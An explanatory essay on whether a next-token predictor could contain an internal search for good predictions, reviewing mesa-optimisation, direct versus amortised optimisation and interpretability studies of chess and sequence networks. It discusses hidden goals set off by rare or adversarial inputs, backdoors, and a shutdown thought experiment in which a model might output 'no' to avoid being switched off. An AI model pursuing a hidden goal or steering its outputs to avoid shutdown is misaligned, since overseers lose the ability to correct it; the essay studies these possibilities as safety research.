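# Could a next-token predictor be a direct optimiser, and would adversarial inputs make it fail at random?

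## What the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Engineers call these pieces tokens, and most are about as long as a word. To write a response, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

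Willison (2023) quotes an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in which someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". On Shanahan's account, the person is really asking which words are most likely to follow that opening, given the statistics of a vast body of public text, rather than who first walked on the Moon.

A network trained only to predict might still contain a process that searches, each time the network runs, for the best prediction it can find. Prediction would then be the criterion for a search inside the model, as well as the standard its makers used to score it. The common conclusion that a language model has no goal of its own may therefore be too quick. If such a search exists, some inputs will presumably make it go wrong. Its errors could be random, or they could consistently serve some other goal,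 and the difference matters a great deal for safety.

### How training scores a prediction

During training the text already exists, so the right answer is always at hand. The network reads the tokens up to some point and assigns probabilities to what follows, and the training program looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Over a text of N tokens, the quantity that training minimises is the average penalty:

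L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the network assigned to it given all the earlier tokens. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If it gave that token only 0.01, the loss is 4.6 nats. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates which small change to each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) would lower the loss, and makes those changes.

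Because the loss is logarithmic, its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation, mistakes included. Suppose that after a certain kind of sentence people write "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. A model that gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 nats. A model that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76 nats, because its loss is so high whenever the answer is "no".

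The formula sets the score but doesn't specify how the network achieves it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people who call a model "just" a next-token predictor confuse the two. Evolution selected human beings for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training a network on prediction need not produce one whose internal steps consist of working out the next token. The analogy shows only that we can't safely infer the mechanism from the score. The mechanism could still be a search for the best prediction.

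### Searching for an answer, or having learned one

Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, published by the AI safety company Conjecture, supplies the terms "direct optimiser" and "amortised optimiser". A direct optimiser searches afresh in each new case for the answer that scores best on some criterion. An amortised optimiser has learned a mapping from inputs to good answers and applies it without a new search. The term "amortised" is borrowed from accounting, where it means spreading a cost over time. Here, learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but that computation is spread over many later uses, each of which takes little.

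Chess shows the difference. A tree-search program starts from the position on the board, generates the legal moves, then the replies to each move, then the replies to those, and picks the move that leads to the best results in the tree it has just built. It builds a new tree for every decision. A network that has learned from millions of games can instead take in the position and name a move at once, with no tree at all. In symbols, the direct optimiser computes

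answer(x) = the y that maximises S(x, y)

separately for each new case x, where S is its criterion. The amortised optimiser's work happens earlier. Training picks the weights φ of a function f so as to minimise the average error of f(xᵢ; φ) against known good answers yᵢ, and from then on the answer to any new x is simply f(x; φ). The loss in the last section has exactly this second form, with the text so far as x and the token that came next as y. Going by how people train them, then, language models are amortised optimisers.

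The two kinds also fail differently. Millidge points out that a tree-search program needs only the rules of chess and a great deal of computing power to become arbitrarily good, and that its behaviour can depart arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortised system given an unfamiliar input can only generalise from its examples. Even with unlimited computing power, the direct optimiser would find the best solution, while the amortised one would find the best estimate of what solutions look like, given its data. One of Millidge's examples is asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves the problem of making AI safe. The training text contains no such book, but it does contain speculation about what one might say, and a model that got better at its trained objective would get better at producing that speculation.

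Many real systems mix the two. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, runs a tree search but uses learned networks to guide which moves it examines and to estimate how good a position is. For this reason, *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of the essay, treats the two kinds as ends of a spectrum, which seems more accurate than a strict division.

This question concerns a mixture that nobody designs. In a postscript, Millidge's essay for Conjecture raises the possibility that amortised training might create a direct optimiser inside the network, because the best way to get the right answer to some problems is to solve them directly. Researchers call a trained model that runs its own optimisation process a mesa-optimiser. Its criterion may not match the objective that training minimised. Millidge was "pretty uncertain" how likely training was to produce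 a direct optimiser, and thought the networks of the time made powerful ones hard to build.

### Characters, fixed text and inputs that break models

Predicting text means predicting its authors and speakers. A model continuing a swindler's letter will do better if its probabilities reflect what the swindler wants. A simulated character is the author or speaker whose text the model is continuing; forum writers also say "simulacrum" or "mask". Such a character can have goals and make plans. If a story follows a chess player working out a move, the model may have to work out a move too. That search would serve the character's aim of winning the game, whereas a search for the best prediction would have a different criterion and would happen regardless of which character the model was simulating.

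In offline training, a model learns from a fixed body of text that its outputs cannot change. If the model gives the hundredth token a low probability, the hundred-and-first is still whatever the human author wrote, so the model cannot make the text easier to predict by guessing in a certain way. If a chatbot's makers adjust it according to how people react to its replies, however, its outputs help determine what it learns from next.

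An adversarial input is one on which a model makes a serious mistake even though it does well on similar inputs. The familiar examples come from image recognition, where a change too slight for a person to notice in a picture can make a network name the wrong object with high confidence. Researchers usually find such inputs by searching for them, but one could also turn up by chance. An adversarial input can look ordinary, whereas an out-of-distribution input is any input unlike the training data, whether the model handles it well or badly.

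### The exchange of April 2023

*No, really, it predicts next tokens* combined these ideas in April 2023. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, in answer to several tweets by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. The author, who disclaimed any expertise in the field, took Yudkowsky to be suggesting that something under the surface of a language model might be pursuing its own plans. The post denied this, arguing that training had optimised every part of the model to predict tokens, so any goals that showed up in the output had to belong to the simulated characters, which it called "masks".

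The author argued for the claim with a thought experiment. A model will be shut off forever unless its next token is "no", and it contains this knowledge, but the character it is simulating would say "never gonna give you up". The author predicted that the model would output the first token of the lyric and be shut off, and that it would output "no" only if the character would say it. A footnote allowed that training might in principle produce a mesa-optimiser that steered the output away from good prediction, but the author thought this unlikely for a model trained offline and as a single unit.

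One commenter did not accept the division between model and character. The commenter argued that some questions, such as which move is best in a given chess position, cannot be answered without something like search, so a model that answers them must contain an optimiser. If you ask a person to play the part of "John" and John then finds the best move, the chess skill belongs to the person. The commenter added that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, still plays above a rating of 2400 with its search switched off, better than 99 per cent of human players. The commenter took this as a sign of powerful planning inside the network, but strong play does not show whether the network plans or has only learned good moves. If it has only learned good moves, the result counts against the premise that such questions need something like search.

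Robert_AIZI, a reader who agreed with the post, suggested that Millidge's distinction explained why the author was right: language models consist of heuristics learned in training, which are enough to predict tokens, so the models don't need long-term goals. The author replied that the distinction had instead exposed a gap in the post. The post had treated the underlying model as amortised and had allowed that characters might be either kind of optimiser. It had dismissed a hidden direct optimiser aimed at something other than prediction, but had not considered a direct optimiser inside the model, separate from any character, that was aimed at prediction itself. "I can't say I can rule it out," the author wrote, adding that such an optimiser would become more likely as models grew.

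This concession mattered because it applied to the thought experiment. A process that plans in order to predict well might seem to have a reason to say "no" and stay switched on, whatever the character would have said. The author still expected it not to, because offline training never rewards a model for influencing the text it receives, but admitted that the argument was not conclusive.

Adversarial inputs came up in a separate dispute about whether a network could contain a hidden goal that stays inactive until a rare trigger. A commenter observed that ordinary image recognisers have adversarial examples and that the part of a language model that switches on goal-directed computation probably has them too. The author first took this to mean backdoors, which are triggers that someone plants on purpose, but after a correction separated two cases. In the first, an odd input might set off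 a simulated character with goals at the wrong moment, which could be dangerous. In the second, the model is a direct optimiser for prediction, and the input might cause it to do "some wrong optimization". The author saw no use in describing this second case as a different goal taking over, because training had pointed the optimiser's normal goal at prediction and "the deviation is essentially random".

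The remark to examine is the last one, which the author made in passing, without an experiment or derivation to support it. It concerns a kind of optimiser that the author, in the same comment, called highly unlikely in anything near the models of 2023. The sensible reading of "random" is that the errors serve no consistent goal. They are not random like dice rolls, because a network computes the same probabilities each time it receives the same input. Suppose a hundred adversarial inputs each lead a model to put high probability on a wrong token. The deviation is random if the tokens are unrelated, but directed if they all tend to persuade the reader to leave the model running, even if no single token looks suspicious.

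### Which models this is about

"Pure predictor" describes a base model, which has had only next-token training. As *Next token prediction is a misleading term* explains, that training is only the first of several steps in making a language model. The assistants that people use in 2026 have had further training. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the weights further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's replies, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This second method breaks the condition that training be offline, as the 2023 post acknowledged, because the feedback depends on what the model has said.

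In a small test, one reader in the thread tried the shut-off example on ChatGPT and GPT-4, telling them to play a devoted fan of Rick Astley who answers everything with the same song. When threatened with being shut off unless they said "no", they said it about two thirds of the time. This is weak evidence about base models, since both systems had been trained further to follow instructions. Other readers pointed out that the threat may have worked as a newer instruction overriding the old one. Alternatively, the character may have preferred not to be shut down.

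For a base model, this question has four parts. Can training that scores only prediction produce a search for the best prediction? Would that search aim only at the next token, or at some state of the world in which its predictions come true? Which part of the search would an adversarial input disturb? When the model fails, do its errors serve another goal? The last question would still matter if the answer to the first were no, because a wholly amortised network also has adversarial inputs and can also simulate characters with goals.

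## What a direct optimiser for prediction would compute

A chess program searches for a move, but it is less obvious what a next-token predictor would search for, because it outputs a list of probabilities. Any useful search must happen while the network is still working out how likely each continuation is. Once it has those likelihoods, they are already the list with the best expected score, so searching over other lists would be redundant.

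### Stating a belief takes no search

Suppose three tokens could come next, and a model's internal calculations give them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Call these numbers the model's belief. If the model outputs them unchanged, its expected penalty, judged by that same belief, is

0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.80 nats

where the second number in each product is minus the log of the stated probability. If it outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 instead, the expected penalty rises to 0.97 nats.

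No list does better than 0.80, and the proof is short. Write pᵢ for the believed probability of token i and qᵢ for the stated one. The expected penalty splits into two parts:

−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first part, the entropy of the belief, does not depend on what the model states. Here it is 0.80 nats. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL for short), which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the believed ones. For the list of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 it is 0.17 nats. It can never be negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 for every positive z, and so

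Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σ qᵢ − Σ pᵢ = 0

Reversing the sign gives the result. The two sides are equal only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ, so every choice other than stating the belief is worse.

Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, call a penalty with this property strictly proper and write that under it "honesty is the best policy". Some penalties lack this property, and training on them can favour exaggerated probabilities. If the penalty were one minus the probability given to the actual token, the average penalty in the example would be 0.46 for reporting the true probabilities but only 0.30 for putting all the probability on the first token.

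The proof takes the belief as given. A model that honestly reports a poor belief still scores poorly, and it can improve its score only by forming a better belief.

### Looking for the explanation

Millidge's essay for Conjecture gives a formula for direct inference that shows what such a search would involve:

θ* = the θ that minimises KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)]

Here x is the data and θ stands for the hidden facts that explain it. For a language model, x is the text so far, and θ might include who is writing, what they know and what they want. The function q is the search's current guess about those facts, and p(x, θ) is the joint probability of the text and those facts.

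A commenter on the essay objected that this formula compares a distribution over θ with a joint distribution over x and θ. The commenter thought the comparison should be with the posterior, p(θ | x), which is the probability of each explanation given the text, and that the search should adjust the settings of q rather than θ itself. The commenter was right about the notation, but using the posterior would not change which guess scores best. Since p(x, θ) equals p(θ | x) times p(x), and p(x) is the same for every explanation, the switch changes every guess's score by the same amount. The joint probability is also more practical because it can be computed for one candidate at a time, whereas the posterior is what the search is meant to find.

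For a next-token predictor, the procedure would go roughly as follows. The search proposes an explanation and scores it by

ln p(θ) + ln p(x | θ)

The first term is how plausible the explanation was before any text appeared, and the second is how well it would have predicted the text so far. The search uses the scores to propose better candidates and stops when it no longer finds any. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and averages the candidates' predictions:

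p(next | x) = Σ p(θ | x) × p(next | x, θ)

That average is the belief, and the network outputs it unchanged.

*Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a small, hand-written version of this. It uses a separate language model for each level of chess skill. Given a game, the program adds up the surprisal (minus the log of the probability) of the moves under each model, then predicts the player's moves using only the model with the lowest total. The candidate explanations are the possible skill levels of the player, and the criterion is fit to the game so far. The program takes two shortcuts. It treats all levels as equally plausible initially, and it uses only the best-fitting model rather than averaging across models.

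With harder text, the list of candidates becomes far too long to write out. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (2023) describes an imaginary web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The page's writer only had to multiply, but a predictor must factorise each product to predict what follows it. The same asymmetry holds for a page that gives the hash of a piece of text before the text itself, because a hash function scrambles text into a short string in a way that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. In both cases, the text the model must predict is the hidden cause of the text it has already read.

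Yudkowsky's last example is a person making up nonsense words. He imagines a mind that has read the person's entire social media history and assigns a 20% probability to "mongo" as the next word. He guesses that most of the work would go into figuring out who is talking, and that producing the word would be easy. This fits the proof above, in which all the difficulty lies in forming the belief.

But none of this requires a search. An amortised network could learn which spelling mistakes go with which kinds of writer, and how those writers tend to continue, then map the text directly to probabilities. Ideally it would reach the same posterior as the direct optimiser. On familiar text, their outputs might be indistinguishable.

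### The weak chess player

In chess, a search for good predictions and a search that serves a simulated character can lead to different moves. Suppose a model is reading the record of a game. The player to move has a winning move that is hard to spot and a tempting move that loses the queen. The player has already made one poor move. With invented numbers and only two possible explanations, the calculation looks like this:

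| | Weak player | Strong player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before the game | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance of making the earlier poor move | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Probability after seeing that move | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chance of blundering now | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Chance of finding the winning move now | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Averaging the two explanations gives the blunder a probability of 57% and the winning move 14%, so a search for the best prediction puts most of its probability on the blunder. A search for the character's best chance of winning, using all the model's chess ability, would output the winning move. If that search gave the blunder only 2% and the blunder was the next move in the text, the penalty would be 3.9 nats instead of 0.56.

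A model could also arrive at the blunder by simulating the weak player's shortsighted thinking. The output would then match the best prediction even though the simulated thinking aimed at winning. So the chess example separates the two criteria, but we can't tell from a blunder in the output which process produced it.

Real chess systems differ in the same way. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that existing engines, including an open-source version of AlphaZero, do not predict human moves well. Maia, a network adapted from AlphaZero but trained on human games, predicts them much more accurately, and developers can tune it to a particular skill level. Its successor predicts them better than Maia does, and *Maia-2* (2024) finds the difference largest on errors and blunders. According to *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves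 in Chess* (2025), Maia predicts moves without tree search, so even in chess, good prediction does not require a programmed search.

Maia has to be given the level of play, as does the system in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), which receives both players' ratings at the start of each game record. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, instead trained a network on the moves alone, so it had to infer how good the players were. From the normal starting position, the network won 69.6% of its games against the weakest setting of a standard chess engine. When each game began with 20 random moves, it won only 16.7%. When Karvonen added a pattern associated with skilled players to the network's internal activity, it won 43.2% of the games that began with random moves. He suggests that, after random moves, the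 network may predict as if the players were weak. If so, it can play better chess than it does when predicting weak players' moves.

The example depends on the blunder being the most likely move. Suppose the weak player finds the winning move 30% of the time and makes each of seven different mistakes 10% of the time. The winning move is then the most likely one, so a program that always picks the most likely token will play better than the person it is predicting. A commenter on *No, really, it predicts next tokens* made a similar point about people in general, suggesting that if their mistakes differ, smoothing them out may give something superhuman. *Transcendence* (2024), which trained a next-token predictor on chess games, claims in its subtitle that generative models can outperform the experts who train them.

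With a strong player, the two searches lead to the same output. Finding the best move then helps predict the next token, so the search for the best prediction may contain the search for the best move. Later in the 2023 thread on *No, really, it predicts next tokens*, its author accepted a similar picture, in which general-purpose machinery in the network builds a temporary model of whatever is producing the text, and the network may then take its prediction from that model. A character's planning would happen inside the temporary model, and a direct optimiser for prediction, if there were one, would be the machinery that builds it.

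### Why training might build a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimiser. The paper defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is an optimiser in this sense. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because it does not search for ways to do so.

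A commenter on Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" said that a direct optimiser sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser. The main difference is that a programmer can write a direct optimiser by hand, whereas a mesa-optimiser comes out of training. A next-token predictor that was a direct optimiser would search possible explanations of the text for ones that account for it well. Some networks would be hard to classify. One that always compares the same eight skill levels is hardly searching, while one that makes up new candidate explanations and improves them clearly is. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition.

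The first reason to expect such a search is that predicting the next token sometimes takes a lot of inference. A commenter in the 2023 thread gave the example of source code, where a model has to work out what the visible lines are meant to do and find a logical continuation, all in one run of the network. The same is true of mathematical proofs and ordinary arguments. Yudkowsky adds that people spend hours or days on much of the text that a model must predict immediately.

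A second reason is that a search adapts to cases nobody prepared for. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose that a task comes in N varieties, each needing a completely different approach, and that training can do a total of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the remaining options. Training can spend these bits on tuning the network for each variety, or on building a search that contributes x bits every time the network runs. Building the search costs f(x). The amount of optimisation that each case receives is then

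(P − f(x))/N + x

Search helps more when the task is more varied. Suppose P = 10,000 and each bit of search takes 100 bits to build. With 10 varieties, tuning alone gives each case 1,000 bits, and adding a 20-bit search lowers that to 820. With 1,000 varieties, tuning alone gives each case only 10 bits, and the same search raises that to 28.

Internet text is extremely varied, but the model's assumption that each kind needs its own approach fits it badly. Grammar learned from recipes also helps with court judgments, and for a rule that works across many kinds of text, N is in effect small. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The model does give a reason to expect search in the parts of text where little carries over from one case to the next, such as long calculations.

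They also argue that a search can be a compact way to store a complicated skill. The instructions for finding a path through any maze may be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze, so a training process that favours simple solutions could end up with the general method. And because people often pursue goals, a network that predicts people may need machinery for reasoning about the pursuit of goals, which it could then reuse for other purposes. Without that reuse, the argument from predicting people supports only searches on behalf of simulated characters, not a search for good predictions.

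### Why it might not

Most current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed sequence of layers. One trip through the layers, from text to probabilities, is called a forward pass. The network can't add layers when a problem is hard, and Millidge's essay gave this as a reason to think that powerful internal optimisers would be difficult to build. In chess, for example, with about 30 legal moves in each position, looking four moves ahead means considering about 30⁴, or 810,000, positions. A network can do many calculations in parallel, but it has to work out the result of a move before it can evaluate that result, so each further move of lookahead uses more layers.

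One commenter replied that Millidge's essay was too confident about what a direct optimiser requires. The commenter argued that the idea that it needs loops and repetition comes largely from programs that search through trees or graphs, and that nobody really knows what architecture is necessary. Loop-free networks can compute a very large range of functions. The objection seems right, at least for short searches. A programmer can replace a loop that runs 20 times with 20 copies of the same step, and a network could do something similar across its layers. The network's fixed depth would limit how long the search could continue.

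The same commenter thought that models' success at imitating people who pursue goals suggested something close to search inside the forward pass. Another disagreed, arguing that with so much training a network could have learned rules of thumb that together produce goal-directed behaviour. The second commenter has the stronger argument under the definition that Hubinger and colleagues use, because behaviour alone can't show which algorithm a network runs. Researchers have to examine the network's internals, as they did in the experiments described in the next section.

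A learned mapping also takes less computation to run than a search. Hubinger and colleagues observe that developers of many models spend far more computation on training than on any single use, which makes it sensible to do most of the optimisation in advance. They expect any pressure towards fast computation to make mesa-optimisers less likely. Next-token training doesn't penalise a transformer for using more layers on a token, because every token gets the same number whether or not the network needs them. But a search would take up layers and weights that the network could use for other things, so it has to lower the loss by more than those other uses would.

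Gradient descent also has to be able to reach it through small changes. If a network needs most of a search procedure in place before its predictions improve, training may never get there, however good the finished version would be. This could happen in the hash example. A model that cannot reverse the hash does best by giving each character a probability equal to its overall frequency. If the hidden text consists of characters drawn evenly from a set of 64, this gives a loss of 4.16 nats per character. A partial attempt at reversing the hash would almost never do better, so training would have no improvement to build on. A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* suspected that models would memorise such sequences when they appeared more than once, and would gain more from the huge supply of easier text.

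On balance, these arguments suggest that a single forward pass is unlikely to contain a large, general search but could plausibly contain a few short, specialised ones. A network might make a quick learned guess about who is writing and what they are doing, then use a few layers to improve it where the text is difficult.

### One pass or many tokens

The limit on depth loosens when a model generates text. Each token goes back in at the bottom layer, so a later pass can continue where an earlier one stopped. A network with 100 layers that writes 50 tokens can carry out a chain of up to 5,000 steps. Millidge's essay for Conjecture treats optimisers that form across passes as a separate possibility. A model might also hide extra information in its choice of words for later passes to use. One commenter noticed that GPT-4 usually wrote better code when it set out a plan first, and took this as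 a sign that the model could not search a long tree of possibilities internally but could do some of that search in writing.

Offline training does little to encourage this kind of search as an aid to prediction, because it never rewards the model for writing text that would make its later calculations easier. A commenter in the 2023 thread concluded that next-token training rewards internal search rather than search written out in text.

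A model trained only on prediction will still write out reasoning when it continues text in which a person would do so. If it is continuing a mathematician's notes, it may try one approach, drop it and try another. This is a real search, and it may run for thousands of tokens, but it looks for a proof, as the mathematician would. A search for the best prediction would have to happen mostly within each forward pass, where it would help determine what this mathematician is likely to write next.

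Mistakes in a text can also affect the prediction of what comes next. A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* described asking ChatGPT for chess analysis, in which it wrongly said that a queen had been captured and then continued as if that were true. A predictor that computes the best explanation of the text so far would use such a mistake as evidence about the author. If the best explanation is that the author is a careless analyst, the best prediction is that more mistakes will follow.

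## What has been found inside trained networks

The closest known case of a network that searches for good predictions comes from small transformers trained on sequences of numbers instead of text. Researchers built them to study in-context learning, in which a language model gets better at a task as it reads examples of it, with no change to its weights. One proposed explanation is that the network treats the examples as a small training set and runs gradient descent during the forward pass to fit a temporary model to them. This model would be held in the network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next.

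*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022) tested this on regression problems, in which a network sees pairs of inputs and outputs and must predict the output for a new input. Some trained networks behaved very much like gradient descent. In other cases, training produced the same weights that the researchers had written by hand to implement gradient descent.

### Gradient descent in one layer

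Later experiments used next-item prediction, which is closer to how language models learn. Each item in a sequence was a vector (a list of numbers), obtained by multiplying the previous vector by a hidden matrix and adding noise. The experimenters drew a new matrix for every sequence, so a network could not store the right one in its weights and had to work it out from the earlier vectors. The penalty was the squared error of the prediction, which amounts to a language model's logarithmic penalty if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width.

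A version with single numbers shows what a trained layer does. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, where the hidden multiplier is 2 and the right prediction is 8. Gradient descent starts from a guess of w = 0 and measures how badly the guess accounts for the two steps already seen:

E(w) = ½[(2 − w × 1)² + (4 − w × 2)²]

The slope of E at w = 0 is −10. With a step size of 0.1, the guess moves to w = 1, and the prediction for the next number is 1 × 4 = 4.

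An attention layer, the part of a transformer that lets each position draw on earlier ones, can reach the same answer without ever calculating w. It multiplies the current number, 4, by each earlier number and uses the results as weights on whatever came next. After 1 came 2, and after 2 came 4, so the layer computes

0.1 × [(4 × 1) × 2 + (4 × 2) × 4] = 0.1 × 40 = 4

The two calculations agree for any sequence because they are the same sum in a different order:

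(η Σ sᵢ sᵢ₋₁) × sₜ = η Σ sᵢ (sᵢ₋₁ × sₜ)

Here sₜ is the current item, η is the step size, and the sum runs over the items seen so far. The left side applies the improved guess, and the right side is what the attention layer computes. The same rearrangement works for vectors and matrices. Further layers can take further steps. In the example, a second step gives w = 1.5 and a prediction of 6, and a third gives w = 1.75 and a prediction of 7.

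After training, single-layer networks carried out this step almost exactly. They used attention without the softmax, the operation that makes the attention weights positive and makes them add up to one. In six-layer networks of the same kind, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (one unit of an attention layer) with 16 and lose almost no performance. Standard transformers, which include the softmax, also came close. Their early layers joined each vector to the one before it, which creates the pairs that gradient descent needs. The error of a seven-layer network then fell along the sequence almost exactly as it did for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm. That algorithm does better than plain gradient descent because it also rescales the problem so that each step makes more progress.

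This is a small-scale version of the search for an explanation. The hidden matrix is the explanation, the criterion is how well it fits the sequence so far, and the network uses the result to predict. The sequences have no author with aims of its own, so the search can only serve prediction. Its criterion still differs slightly from the training objective, because training scored each network on the next vector, which it hadn't seen, while the search reduces the error on vectors it has already read. Reducing that error improves the prediction only as long as the same rule keeps producing the sequence.

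The search is also modest, because the error curve has a single lowest point, the number of layers fixes the number of steps, and the network doesn't compare rival explanations. Someone applying Hubinger and colleagues' definition strictly could object that the network doesn't explicitly represent the objective, only a formula for following its slope. That objection has some force for a one-layer network, but "optimiser" seems a fair description when several layers keep improving the same guess.

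The researchers also tested these networks on regression examples in a format they had not been trained on, with inputs and outputs alternating as separate tokens. The early layers still paired neighbouring tokens, so they also paired each output with the next, unrelated input. Three examples therefore produced three real pairs and two false ones. The later layers optimised as usual, but on this wrongly paired data. The predictions were less accurate than the examples made possible, and for a while they got worse as more examples were added. Adding a trained separator token between examples helped considerably.

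### Do language models do this?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that researchers had confused the claim that weights exist with which a transformer performs gradient descent on a particular task with the claim that transformers trained on ordinary text do so whatever the task. In their view, the experiments supported only the first claim, because they trained networks on the same kind of problem used to test them. Training on next-item prediction partly answers this objection, but each of those networks was still trained on a single family of artificial sequences.

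They also compared the hand-written weights with those of LLaMa-7B, a language model from 2023. In a model of that size, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in certain matrices to be zero, and the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This is a good argument against that construction, but other weights could perform the same calculation.

Shen and colleagues' evidence from the order of examples is more general. Ordinary gradient descent averages over its examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues showed LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news-sorting task in ten different orders, its output probabilities changed noticeably. They changed more than those of models fine-tuned on the examples in different orders, even with variants of gradient descent that are somewhat sensitive to order.

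In another test, Shen and colleagues put a few examples in LLaMa-7B's prompt, separately fine-tuned the model on the same examples, and compared the ten most likely next tokens from each version. The two lists overlapped less than lists from two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On the news task, its accuracy was 0.42 with eight examples and 0.69 with 512, and the second figure roughly matches the model's accuracy with a few examples in its prompt. If the model recognises the task from the examples and then uses what it has already learned about it, as Shen and colleagues suggest it may, it is doing amortised prediction.

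None of this rules out a smaller optimisation inside a language model. The fine-tuning comparison involved changing the whole model or one layer's value weights, whereas an internal optimiser might adjust a temporary model that nobody has located. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test every candidate, and conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

Researchers have also found circuits in language models, called induction heads, that use context in a simpler way. They find an earlier place in the text that resembles the current one and predict whatever came next there. Like the number-sequence networks, an induction head first pairs neighbouring items. It then copies from the best match instead of fitting a rule to all the pairs, so it doesn't optimise anything.

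### Estimating a player's skill

Karvonen's chess network is closer to a language model because it learned only by predicting the next character in records of real games. Nobody told it the rules or showed it a board. Karvonen used linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a property off a network's activations, to recover both the position of the pieces and the skill of the players. To check that the network used this information, he altered the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predictions changed to match.

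The skill estimate helps the network predict, though it would be no use for finding the best move. Karvonen's evidence does not show whether the network searches for this estimate or has simply learned which openings and mistakes go with which ratings.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports a process that looks much more like planning. The paper studies the network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine, with the engine's usual tree search switched off. The network takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in one forward pass. It learned by imitating the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network, so it too was a kind of predictor, although the output it predicted came from a search program.

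To find positions where rules of thumb would fail, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, threw out those that a weaker version of the network could solve, and kept about 22,500 that the full network solved. In each one, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again.

They then ran the network twice, once on the puzzle and once on a slightly altered board that called for a different move. Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could copy one square's activations from the altered run into the original run. If the probability of the right move fell sharply, the original activations must have held something the network needed. Copying the square where the follow-up move would land, in layer 10, reduced the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares with no obvious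 part in the calculation, copying even the most important one reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

One attention head often carried information from the landing square of the follow-up move to the landing square of the first move. Cutting that connection, one of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the follow-up move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Because the interventions changed the choice of first move, the network must have been using this information.

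Jenner and colleagues' experiments followed one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which is what they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers more than one sequence of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so depends heavily on the position.

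Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed each intermediate layer's activations through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In many puzzles, a middle layer produced the right move but the final output was a different one. Using much the same selection rules as the earlier study, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate.

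Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When the researchers pushed the activations away from this preference, the network recovered 71.7% of the solutions. Favouring safe moves is presumably a good rule in most positions, but here it raised the network's loss, because the training target would have put almost all the probability on the right move.

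This is the best-documented case of a trained network that mixes something like search with learned habits, and the habits can override the search. The network's mistakes also tend in one direction, towards safety, even though nothing in the training target favoured it.

Leela learned to predict the moves of a very strong player, so the best prediction is also the best move. This makes it harder to tell whether its look-ahead serves to find good moves or to predict that player.

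### Planning a rhyme, and choosing between "a" and "an"

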